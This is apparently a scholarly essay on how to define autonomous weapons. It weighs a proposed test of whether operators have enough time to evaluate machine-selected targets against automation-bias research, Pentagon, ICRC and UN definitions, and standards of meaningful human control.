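Fast judgments can also be good ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes research on experts who recognise patterns from years of experience, but also cites a warning from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that biases affect expert intuition too. Intuition is most likely to be reliable where the same cues keep recurring and people soon learn whether they were right. A radar operator can get that kind of practice in a simulator, but an analyst who approves strikes cannot get it if they rarely hear who was in the building.

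The time test depends only on the claim that hurried people miss things they would otherwise have noticed, which is weaker than the two-system picture.

### When the computer's advice is wrong

Sharkey's objection to letting operators approve a computer's choice relies on Cummings's research on the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy was designing a version that controllers could redirect in flight, so a controller would have to choose which missile to divert when a new target appeared. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how a computer's recommendation would affect that choice.

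In one experiment, 64 undergraduates at the University of Virginia chose which missile to redirect to a new target, after about an hour and a half of training and a quiz they had to pass. Each student made two choices on paper, using a grid that showed which missiles could reach the target and how much time remained to redirect them. In one of the two trials, icons also ranked the candidate missiles. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer's recommendation did not reflect and that made the recommendation wrong.

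The students decided significantly faster with the icons, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Having a recommendation made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart, without percentages.

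This is evidence of automation bias, but not much evidence about time pressure, because the experimenters did not compare different deadlines. Sharkey calls the participants "operators", but they were students, and the new missile had no operators yet. They were also choosing a missile, not judging whether the target was lawful. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the computer in their next prototype should find the missiles that could reach the target but not recommend one.

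In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer.

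Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. This figure includes people who followed good advice, so it is not the rate of automation bias. Many participants were not foolish to rely on advice, since the average score in five practice rounds with no time limit was only 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing.

People switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

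Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

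So most people rejected wrong advice that they could check, even with a deadline for their first answer. Military training may explain why the cadets did better than the civilians, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. The cadets had also scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and took the survey three years after them, when AI was more familiar. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background.

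Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

### Experts with a countdown

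Rosbach and colleagues' experiment bears more directly on the time test, because it varied the time available and used experts. They asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task, this time with an AI's estimates shown to them. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

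| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

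Without AI, the countdown made the experts only somewhat less accurate. It did not make automation bias more frequent, but the experts gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure, and their errors were larger when wrong advice misled them. The difference in error size is tentative because there were only 38 such cases in all.

Hurried experts with AI were more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it. This shows that failing the time test need not mean more mistakes, but it does not refute the test, which counts only the human's evaluation. Higher average accuracy can also hide harm. Laboratories need at least 25 per cent tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, and the AI's advice moved experts' estimates from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side 38 times, and from wrong to correct 29 times.

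Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that advice can help people under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, they gave 35 emergency clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI's summary and recommendations than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. A display that only presents information may therefore avoid automation bias, as Cummings and Guerlain hoped, but lose some of the benefit of good advice.

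Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure increased reliance on a machine and others in which it reduced it. In the experiment by Boussemart and colleagues, 16 participants, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles to missions. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds that participants would use the automated planner, but their overall performance did not change significantly. Several said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had felt too rushed to think of it.

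People can also learn to use advice without simply obeying it. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each judged 2,400 times whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. They benefited from the aid while limiting its misuse, which the paper attributes to inhibitory control, the capacity to hold back a response.

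### More time with nothing new to check

The time test also assumes that operators can evaluate a target if they have enough time, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes in which participants could think for as long as they liked but had nothing new to look at.

In each trial, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each. Each picture carried a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, though participants did not know its responses were random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

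The 135 participants in the first experiment initially answered correctly 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. Accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers. They were more likely to change wrong answers, so they still had some useful memory of the picture.

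Whether they should have trusted the robot depends on how accurate it was. Let p be the participant's accuracy and q the robot's, and assume that they make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the participant is right is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

If p is 72 per cent and the robot is right half the time, this chance is still 72 per cent, and the participant should keep the first answer. If the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 22 per cent, and the participant should switch. Participants could not tell which situation they were in, even with more time, because the robot admitted it was fallible and nobody told them which answers had been correct.

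An operator who sees only a label and a blurred picture is in much the same position. Extra minutes help if the operator can get another camera angle, call headquarters or look up the software's error rate for that kind of vehicle. Without any of these, more time does not raise the limit on how accurate the operator's judgment can be.

Even when people have evidence, the effect of more time depends on when the AI's advice arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with people who were not experts in the tasks. In one, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, participants made their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to abandon it for the AI's recommendation. In both experiments, people with less time tended to stay with the first answer, whether it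 was the AI's or their own.

Targeting software usually shows its label first, so a longer countdown should help operators reject wrong labels. Designers could instead make operators classify the object before they see the label. Mastrianni and colleagues report that asking people for a provisional decision first can make them accept less advice, both good and bad. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly found that people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. When the stakes were higher, people shifted towards relying on the AI even when it was wrong.

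Long deliberation has failed to prevent mistakes outside the laboratory too. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had mistaken it for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The attack was planned and the target was fixed, but Cummings notes that the maps were faulty and the review did not catch the error.

### From the laboratory to combat

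These experiments mostly concern the target's nature, which is only part of what an operator must evaluate under the time test. Participants identified aircraft, remembered symbols or estimated percentages. Even in the simulated drone strikes, they did not have to judge what destroying the target would contribute or whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, so the results cannot show how long those two evaluations take. Most cadets given 10 seconds rejected wrong advice about an aircraft's wings, but this does not show that 10 seconds is enough to evaluate an attack.

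The cadets are the closest to real operators, but they were answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, under no threat. Fear and fatigue would probably make a real operator slower or less careful, while months of practice on one system would make the operator faster. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. The effect of experience on automation bias also varies. Experience reduced reliance on the AI among the pathologists, but *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that badly designed interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users.

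Another difference is that the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time, and armed forces would not field such a poor system. Advice that unreliable gives people good reason to be wary, so the laboratory figures may be too optimistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may hardly look at the next one, even with a minute to spare.

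An armed force could get better figures by testing its own crews with recorded cases on the real display, including some wrong labels and varying the countdown from 5 to 80 seconds. The results would show how accuracy changes with time for that crew and that kind of target. Commanders would still have to decide how many mistakes to accept.

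## Definitions based on human intervention and control

Tests on a crew can show how its accuracy rises with time, but someone still has to decide how much time is enough. Most definitions of autonomous weapons don't require that decision because they depend only on whether a human has to act before the weapon attacks. Standards of meaningful human control also cover how good the human's contribution is. Time is one of their several requirements, but the main versions give no figure for it.

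### The Pentagon's directive

According to Devitt, the most commonly cited definition is the one in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It also includes supervised systems, which operators can override but which can attack without further input. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive kept the core of this definition and only replaced "human" with "operator", according to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version.

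The directive's other main category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, but a weapon that also has an autonomous mode does not qualify for this exemption.

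In the rocket-launcher case, the software marks the vehicle and the operator presses "approve", so the weapon is semi-autonomous whether the operator has 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The directive does not specify what keeping control over the decision requires, so one could object that an operator who cannot check the vehicle has not kept control. A US Senate bill has a very similar definition and requires that a human operator has "previously selected" the targets. The word "previously" specifies the order of events, but not how long the selection should take.

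The revision also explained that a specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new directive because it helps show how much a weapon may choose for itself before it counts as autonomous. A munition is semi-autonomous if its operator sends it against the eight tanks that a drone has just filmed, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of that model in the valley.

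A shortage of time can make a weapon effectively autonomous under the time test, but it can also help a supervised autonomous weapon avoid the directive's usual senior review. Such weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by objects such as missiles, the attacks that leave an operator the least time. In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and Scharre points out that it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical.

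To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This implies that operators need at least enough time to stop the weapon, but not necessarily enough to evaluate its target. Even stopping the weapon can take minutes, as it did on the USS Gettysburg.

The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator again. The United States' *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, justifies this on the grounds that an attack on an authorised target can still be unintended if the facts have changed since the authorisation. For instance, the two sides may have negotiated a ceasefire. The rule limits how long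 an operator's decision remains valid, but it does not ensure that the operator had time to make the decision properly.

A hurried approval could, however, breach the directive's requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have long preferred the word "judgment" to "control", and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes an argument for separating the two. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by reflexively pressing a button to approve the strikes it recommends. The operator in the four-second case fits this description, but under this argument the failure is one of judgment, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

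### The ICRC's definition

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates such a weapon, it triggers a strike itself, in response to sensor information and based on a generalised target profile. Sari presents the ICRC's definition as similar to the Pentagon's, and Lundgren and Wood place both in what they call the standard view, along with the definitions of Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars.

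The two definitions differ slightly in emphasis, with the Pentagon's describing what a weapon can do and the ICRC's describing how a strike comes about. The ICRC's shows more clearly why the operator's time is irrelevant to both, because its only test is whether sensor data or a person triggered the strike.

### The United Nations text

In September 2025 the expert group in Geneva was working with a draft close to these two definitions. It covered systems that can "select and engage" a target without intervention by a "human user". Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that a few delegations wanted to restore the word "identify" from earlier drafts, and that states understood the word differently. Some took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others took it to mean developing the profile itself. On the second reading, the draft would cover only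 weapons that set their own target profiles, which many autonomous weapons cannot do.

The ICRC suggested keeping the word "identify" and explaining it in a subparagraph. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the December draft restored "identify" and replaced "user" with "operator". In the new subparagraph A, the GGE on LAWS stated that a system is not excluded from the definition just because a human operator sets its target parameters. The Harpy is therefore covered, even though people compiled its library of radar signatures.

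By the final session, this subparagraph had a second sentence excluding systems when people had determined the specific target or group of targets. The exclusion was meant for weapons such as fire-and-forget missiles. Ireland called it a loophole, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland argued that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the more ground it covers. Brazil had proposed an addition about the time and circumstances of the attack, which Panama, Nigeria and Ireland supported.

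Brazil and Ireland were worried about too much time passing between the human decision and the attack, whereas an engagement fails the time test when the operator has too little time to evaluate the target before deciding.

Delegates also argued about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets", which would mean that a human had determined each member of the group. It feared that "a specific group of targets" would let the system pick individual targets from a broader category. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but recorded an explanation shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript. Under this explanation, the phrase refers to a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined. If they specify only a class of objects and the system decides which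 of them to attack, the system is still covered.

This is very close to the Pentagon's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. It also parallels older thinking about target verification. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that the ICRC's 1958 draft rules required a target to belong to a category of recognised military importance and attackers to have "duly identified" it. The chair's explanation does not cover Brazil's concern, because the explanation depends on who determined the targets and not on how long ago.

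The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. That is the official date, which Italy's Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) also gives, although by Human Rights Watch's account the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening. Lundgren and Wood quote the key phrases of the adopted characterization, which differ somewhat from the drafts:

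| | September 2025 draft | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | "select and engage a target" | "identify, select, and engage a target" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Effect on people | Explained in a separate paragraph | Explained in a separate paragraph | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| What is absent | "intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks" | "intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "intervention by a human being operating the system" |

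The official text is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists with the drafts. Anyone applying the paragraph should check the official text, because delegations were still changing the wording in the last week.

The phrase about loss of life probably excludes less than it seems to. The chair recorded that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, so the definition covers a weapon that can kill even if it hits only an empty vehicle. Lundgren and Wood add that debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, which would extend the definition to many systems that engage only objects.

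The last row of the table matters more for the time test. The drafts' criterion was whether a human intervened in identifying, selecting or engaging the target. The adopted wording does not tie intervention to particular tasks, which if anything makes it easier for a token approval to count as intervention.

### Nominal human input

At least one delegation, the State of Palestine, anticipated this problem. It proposed a definition much like the ICRC's and followed it with a paragraph on "a nominal human input after the system's activation", evidently to stop a token approval from taking a weapon outside the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists the proposal among that year's submissions. "Nominal" would also have needed a definition, and a shortage of time would have been an obvious part of it.

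The later texts omit this idea. The December 2025 draft has no clause on nominal input. Its subparagraph on the human role covers people who set target parameters before an attack, and the chair's explanation of the final paragraph covers people who determine the targets. Neither mentions an operator who approves a target the machine has found.

The December draft called for human judgment and control over autonomous weapons. In its comments on the draft, Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on any system that inherently lacks such control. The ban would have made the rules stricter, but it still would not have covered a weapon that waits for someone to press "approve".

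The expert group has two more years to develop an instrument, and the December draft left room for changes to the characterization, so a state could revive the Palestinian clause. The clause would probably meet resistance, because "nominal" is harder to define than words that states have already argued over. By 2025 they had debated "lethal" for a decade, as Varella notes, and they were still debating where to put "specific" in the group's final week.

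### Meaningful human control

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Moyes (2016) developed it with the political scientist Heather Roff in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, which starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second, which is the reason for the word "meaningful", is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense.

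Moyes and Roff listed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human judgment and action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The third element concerns the time available to decide whether to attack and to stop an attack that has begun. It sets no minimum; what counts as timely depends on the attack, much as the required time does in the time test. The standard also requires the operator to understand the technology and the context, so having enough time does not satisfy it alone.

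Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered a shorter version in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. On the account in CNAS (2015), meaningful human control has three components:

1. operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
2. they have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context;
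3. engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

This list does not include time, but an operator needs time to absorb the information or make an informed decision. A testing programme could also show that crews cannot keep up with the display. Time is therefore a means of satisfying each component, and an operator who is well informed after five seconds satisfies them as fully as one who takes five minutes.

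Horowitz and Scharre also warned against defining meaningful human control so strictly that it has never, or only very rarely, existed in war. We would learn little from such a standard about what autonomy changes. The warning is fair and also applies to the time test. Soldiers have often fired artillery at places they could not see, on reports they had no time to check. The time test excludes most of these cases because it requires that the machine has picked out the target, but it still covers some long-accepted air defences.

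The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the required level of human control should vary between weapons. Their scheme builds on Sharkey's levels and by default requires the strictest, in which a human deliberately chooses the target. States could agree on exceptions, depending on the weapon's mission, its environment and how it behaves. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea could operate under a supervisor who has only a veto, while a weapon that searches for people in a town would need stricter control.

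This scheme accounts for time indirectly, because mission and environment largely determine how long an operator needs to evaluate a target. The scheme and the time test will therefore often give the same result. Defending a ship leaves no time for long deliberation, but the exception is defensible because there is little to deliberate about. The scheme's practical advantage is that states can sort missions in advance, without estimating how many seconds an operator needs. Its disadvantage is that the conditions of a permitted mission can change while its agreed category stays the same, for example if the sea around the ship fills with fishing boats.

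Governments have been wary of the term. The December draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations objected that this was too weak. It would do little to prevent hasty approvals, because an operator who trusts the software can approve a target in four seconds in good faith. The adopted report does refer to control as well as human judgment, as the chair told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

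### Machines that understand intent

Some definitions require much more of the machine. In 2017 British military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do this, including a Phalanx firing by itself, so the Ministry of Defence could state that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry loosened the definition in 2022, but it remains narrower than the standard one.

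Lundgren and Wood object that the old definition appears to serve a political aim. A government that defines a type of weapon so that no existing weapon qualifies can renounce it without giving anything up. They think a good definition should leave open whether anyone already has the thing it defines.

In a definition published in 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and for that purpose it can identify, select or attack a target without intervention. The definition allows the weapon to operate with or without human control, whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

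This last point makes the operator almost irrelevant to whether a weapon is autonomous. A weapon with the required software would be autonomous even if a person spent an hour approving each target, and a simpler weapon would not become autonomous just because its operator was rushed. The definition helps identify what kind of machine an army has bought, but it doesn't help determine whether a person could have prevented a particular mistake.

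Lundgren and Wood find this definition both too narrow and too broad. The word "agent" normally implies the ability to take responsibility, which no current machine has. Limiting the definition to physical force leaves out electronic and cyber attacks. They also object to the reference to the purpose of a deployment, because an armed drone sent only to take pictures would not count as an autonomous weapon on that flight unless its overseers switched it to strike mode partway through.

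### A definition for each purpose

In their November 2026 draft, Lundgren and Wood argue against looking for a single definition. Regulators, engineers and philosophers, they say, need different definitions of autonomous weapons, which should share a common base. Similarly, a yellow Labrador can be defined by its species and the genes for its coat, or as a dog that traditionally retrieves game birds. A geneticist needs the first definition, and most other people are better off with the second.

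They take the standard view as a starting point because it is simple and widely accepted. Its main fault is that it covers too much, including landmines and missile defences, and arguably also combat dogs and even a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts messages to them. The word "can" causes a smaller problem, because on a strict reading the regulations would not cover a broken weapon until someone repaired it.

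The base definition therefore covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input" once someone has activated them. Users of the definition then add modules for the kind of system and their purpose. The base definition includes landmines, but a treaty on armed drones could add terms that exclude them.

The time test does not work as a module for this base definition, because modules narrow the definition by picking out particular kinds of autonomous weapon. The time test would widen it to include weapons that receive poor contemporaneous human input, such as an operator pressing "approve" after four seconds. Lundgren and Wood also provide a more general base definition of an "autonomous system", which covers machines that can identify and pursue processes by themselves in support of a goal that a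 human has set. Software that finds and labels vehicles could meet this definition even if a human must give approval before a missile is launched. One could build the time test on this definition by adding the conditions that the system supplies targets for a weapon and that the operator lacks the time to evaluate them.

Their objection to Taddeo and Blanchard would still apply to the result, since a weapon's classification would change with the circumstances of each attack. They give the example of an insurgent who modifies a self-driving car to ram the gates of a military base, and they think it is more natural to say that the car is "being used as" an autonomous weapon than that it is one. The same wording suits the rocket-launcher case. The operator's 20 seconds do not change what kind of weapon the missile system is, but its crew is using it much as they would use one that needed no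 approval.

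## Where the time test and control-based definitions disagree

Six cases show how an intervention-based definition, meaningful human control and the time test can give different answers. Each case needs a few assumptions:

- A ship's gun in automatic mode fires six seconds after it shows the operator an incoming missile, unless the operator stops it. As in the earlier example over open sea, the operator needs nine seconds to evaluate the missile.
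- The same gun waits ten seconds before firing, which gives the operator a ten-second veto window.
- After an hour's planning, a crew sends a loitering munition into a valley to find and strike enemy tanks. It asks nobody before it strikes.
- A cruise missile flies to a building that analysts have chosen and studied for days.
- Software proposes a person as a target. So many other names are waiting that the officer has only 20 seconds to approve or reject this one, although a proper check takes 40 minutes.
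- The officer has an hour for the same proposal.

| Case | Autonomous under an intervention-based definition? | Under meaningful human control? | Effectively autonomous under the time test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun in automatic mode | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Gun with a ten-second veto window | Yes | Probably, if the operator is alert and well informed | No |
| Loitering munition | Yes | Depends on how tightly the plan limits what it can strike | No if the planning covered everything it could strike, otherwise yes |
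| Cruise missile | No | Yes, if the information is accurate | No |
| Proposed person, 20 seconds | No | No | Yes |
| Proposed person, one hour | No | Only if the officer has evidence and can refuse | No |

A weapon with a "yes" in the first column and a "no" in the last still counts as autonomous, because the time test adds cases to those that an intervention-based definition already covers. The gun with the veto window is therefore still autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The two definitions would contradict each other only if someone wanted the time test to replace the older one.

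### Autonomous weapons whose users had time

An intervention-based definition treats the gun's two settings alike, because in both the gun fires unless someone stops it. But the settings differ by four seconds, which may determine whether the operator can recognise that the "missile" is a returning helicopter. The fast missile in the earlier example left the crew 14.7 seconds, so the ship could wait ten seconds.

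The time test, however, does not account for what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is looking at another screen when the window opens, the gun fires without any human evaluation. The legal scholar Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a supervisor who watches constantly becomes overloaded, while one who switches suddenly from an easy task to a demanding one is very likely to make mistakes. If the operator needs three seconds to turn to the right screen, only seven seconds of a ten-second window remain for an evaluation that takes nine.

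Nobody sees the tank before the loitering munition strikes it, so the available time is zero. The engagement passes the test only if the required time is also zero, so planners must already have checked everything the weapon could strike during its flight. Lawyers disagree about whether planners can ever do that. In the earlier valley example, it depended on whether soldiers had closed the road.

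Heller argues that such a weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out rules that people gave it, so the people who chose the category of target decided to kill. This is a good reason to count planning as human evaluation, as the time test does. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye took a similar position in Geneva, saying that references to human judgment and control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Still, people can choose a category carefully without having evaluated any of the objects in it.

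A drone attack in Ukraine shows the difference. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026), operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target, probably propane tanks. The operators could have studied the station for days, since it doesn't move, but while planning the attack they could not have known who would be buying petrol when the drone arrived.

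### Approvals without time to evaluate

The definitions disagree in the opposite direction when a system proposes a person as a target and nothing happens until an officer approves. An intervention-based definition would not count this as an autonomous weapon. Yet an officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 names finishes in about five and a half hours and intervenes 1,000 times without evaluating anyone. Checking every name properly would have taken 667 hours.

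The assumption that the officer has only 20 seconds is essential. The officers who reportedly approved Lavender's proposals in that time may have been free to take longer, so their case is less clear.

People chose the cruise missile's target and had days to study it, but they could still have misidentified it. American planners also had days to study the building they chose in Belgrade, and they mistook the Chinese embassy for a warehouse. That attack would have passed both the time test and an intervention-based definition, but not the standard of meaningful human control that Moyes and Roff proposed, which also requires accurate information.

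### The split-second rifle shot

The soldier who turns a corner and fires within a second falls outside the time test only because no machine picked out the target. A critic might say that condition was added arbitrarily to exclude such cases. Heller sees little cognitive difference between a soldier deciding whether to fire and an operator deciding whether to let an autonomous weapon fire, and people do both badly under pressure. In one experiment he cites, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Anxious officers were wrong in almost 20 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as calm ones.

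There is a reason for the patch, which is that "autonomous" describes who or what chose the target, not how well. The soldier picked out the person at the corner, however carelessly, whereas a hurried operator approves a target that the software picked out. After a bad rifle shot, investigators would look at the soldier's training. After a bad strike that a hurried operator approved, they should examine the targeting software, because a fault in it could recur in every vehicle that carries it.

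Some cases fall in between. Schwarz describes ATLAS, an American army programme for ground vehicles, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. The programme's software searches sensor data and gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The army wanted crews to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand.

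Suppose the gunner has already spotted an enemy tank and is aiming at it when the software marks it. The software's proposal has changed nothing, and the shot is like the soldier's. If the mark appears first and the gunner fires two seconds later at something they hadn't noticed, the machine has selected the target. The test therefore needs a further condition, that the operator had not picked out the target before the software marked it. That can be hard to prove, but the vehicle's records might show whether the gunner aimed before or after the mark appeared.

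### Time without information

The officer who has an hour passes the time test but may still have no real control. Suppose the screen shows a name, a photograph and a score of 87 out of 100, and the officer cannot open the phone records behind the score. The officer will have read everything available within five minutes. One can again say that the missing evidence makes the required time unlimited, but that implies the officer needs a longer deadline rather than the phone records.

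Schwarz also worries that people often cannot tell how the software reached its result. In one of her examples, a neural network meant to distinguish wolves from dogs had learned to look at the background, since wolves often appear on snow and dogs on grass. Someone who saw only the label "wolf" could not discover this, however long they had. But if they could see the animal, they could recognise a dog without knowing about the snow. Independent evidence about the target is therefore usually more useful than an explanation of the software. The explanation matters most when the operator has little evidence besides a score, as may be the case with a suspected militant.

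Suppose the officer can open the phone records and concludes after half an hour that the phone belongs to a militant's brother. If a superior can order the attack anyway, the officer had the time and the information but not the authority to stop it. The superior may have control instead, but only if they have looked at the evidence too.

An officer may also have the authority to refuse and never use it. If a rejection requires a written explanation and an approval takes one click, many officers will approve when in doubt. An army could check for this by adding known false targets to the queue. If officers have an hour for each name and still approve most of the false ones, lack of time is not the problem.

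Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to explain what the officer lacks. In this view, control over a lethal decision is morally meaningful only if people have adequate knowledge, can form reasonable expectations about the outcome, and make the decision themselves, free from duress and undue influence. Having an hour does not by itself meet any of these conditions, though they are hard to meet without enough time. That time can also come before launch, as it does in the closed valley.

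### How much time is sufficient?

Sharkey requires that an operator have "sufficient time" but does not say how much. Cook criticizes meaningful human control as a whole for similar vagueness, calling the standard useless and potentially harmful until someone specifies what it means in practice.

The law of armed conflict already relies on terms that are just as open to interpretation. Attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify a target. Additional Protocol I also protects enemies who "should be recognized" as surrendering or incapacitated, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that this wording makes the attacker's actual belief irrelevant. Sari's article for the Lieber Institute discusses the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, in which the appeals judges considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the object attacked,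 given the information available.

By analogy, an operator has enough time if a reasonable person trained for that post could complete the three evaluations with the certainty that the attack requires. If three experienced crews need 35, 45 and 60 seconds to evaluate recordings of similar targets, then 20 seconds is clearly too little and 90 clearly enough. Reasonable people could disagree about 50 seconds, but the other two cases would still be clear.

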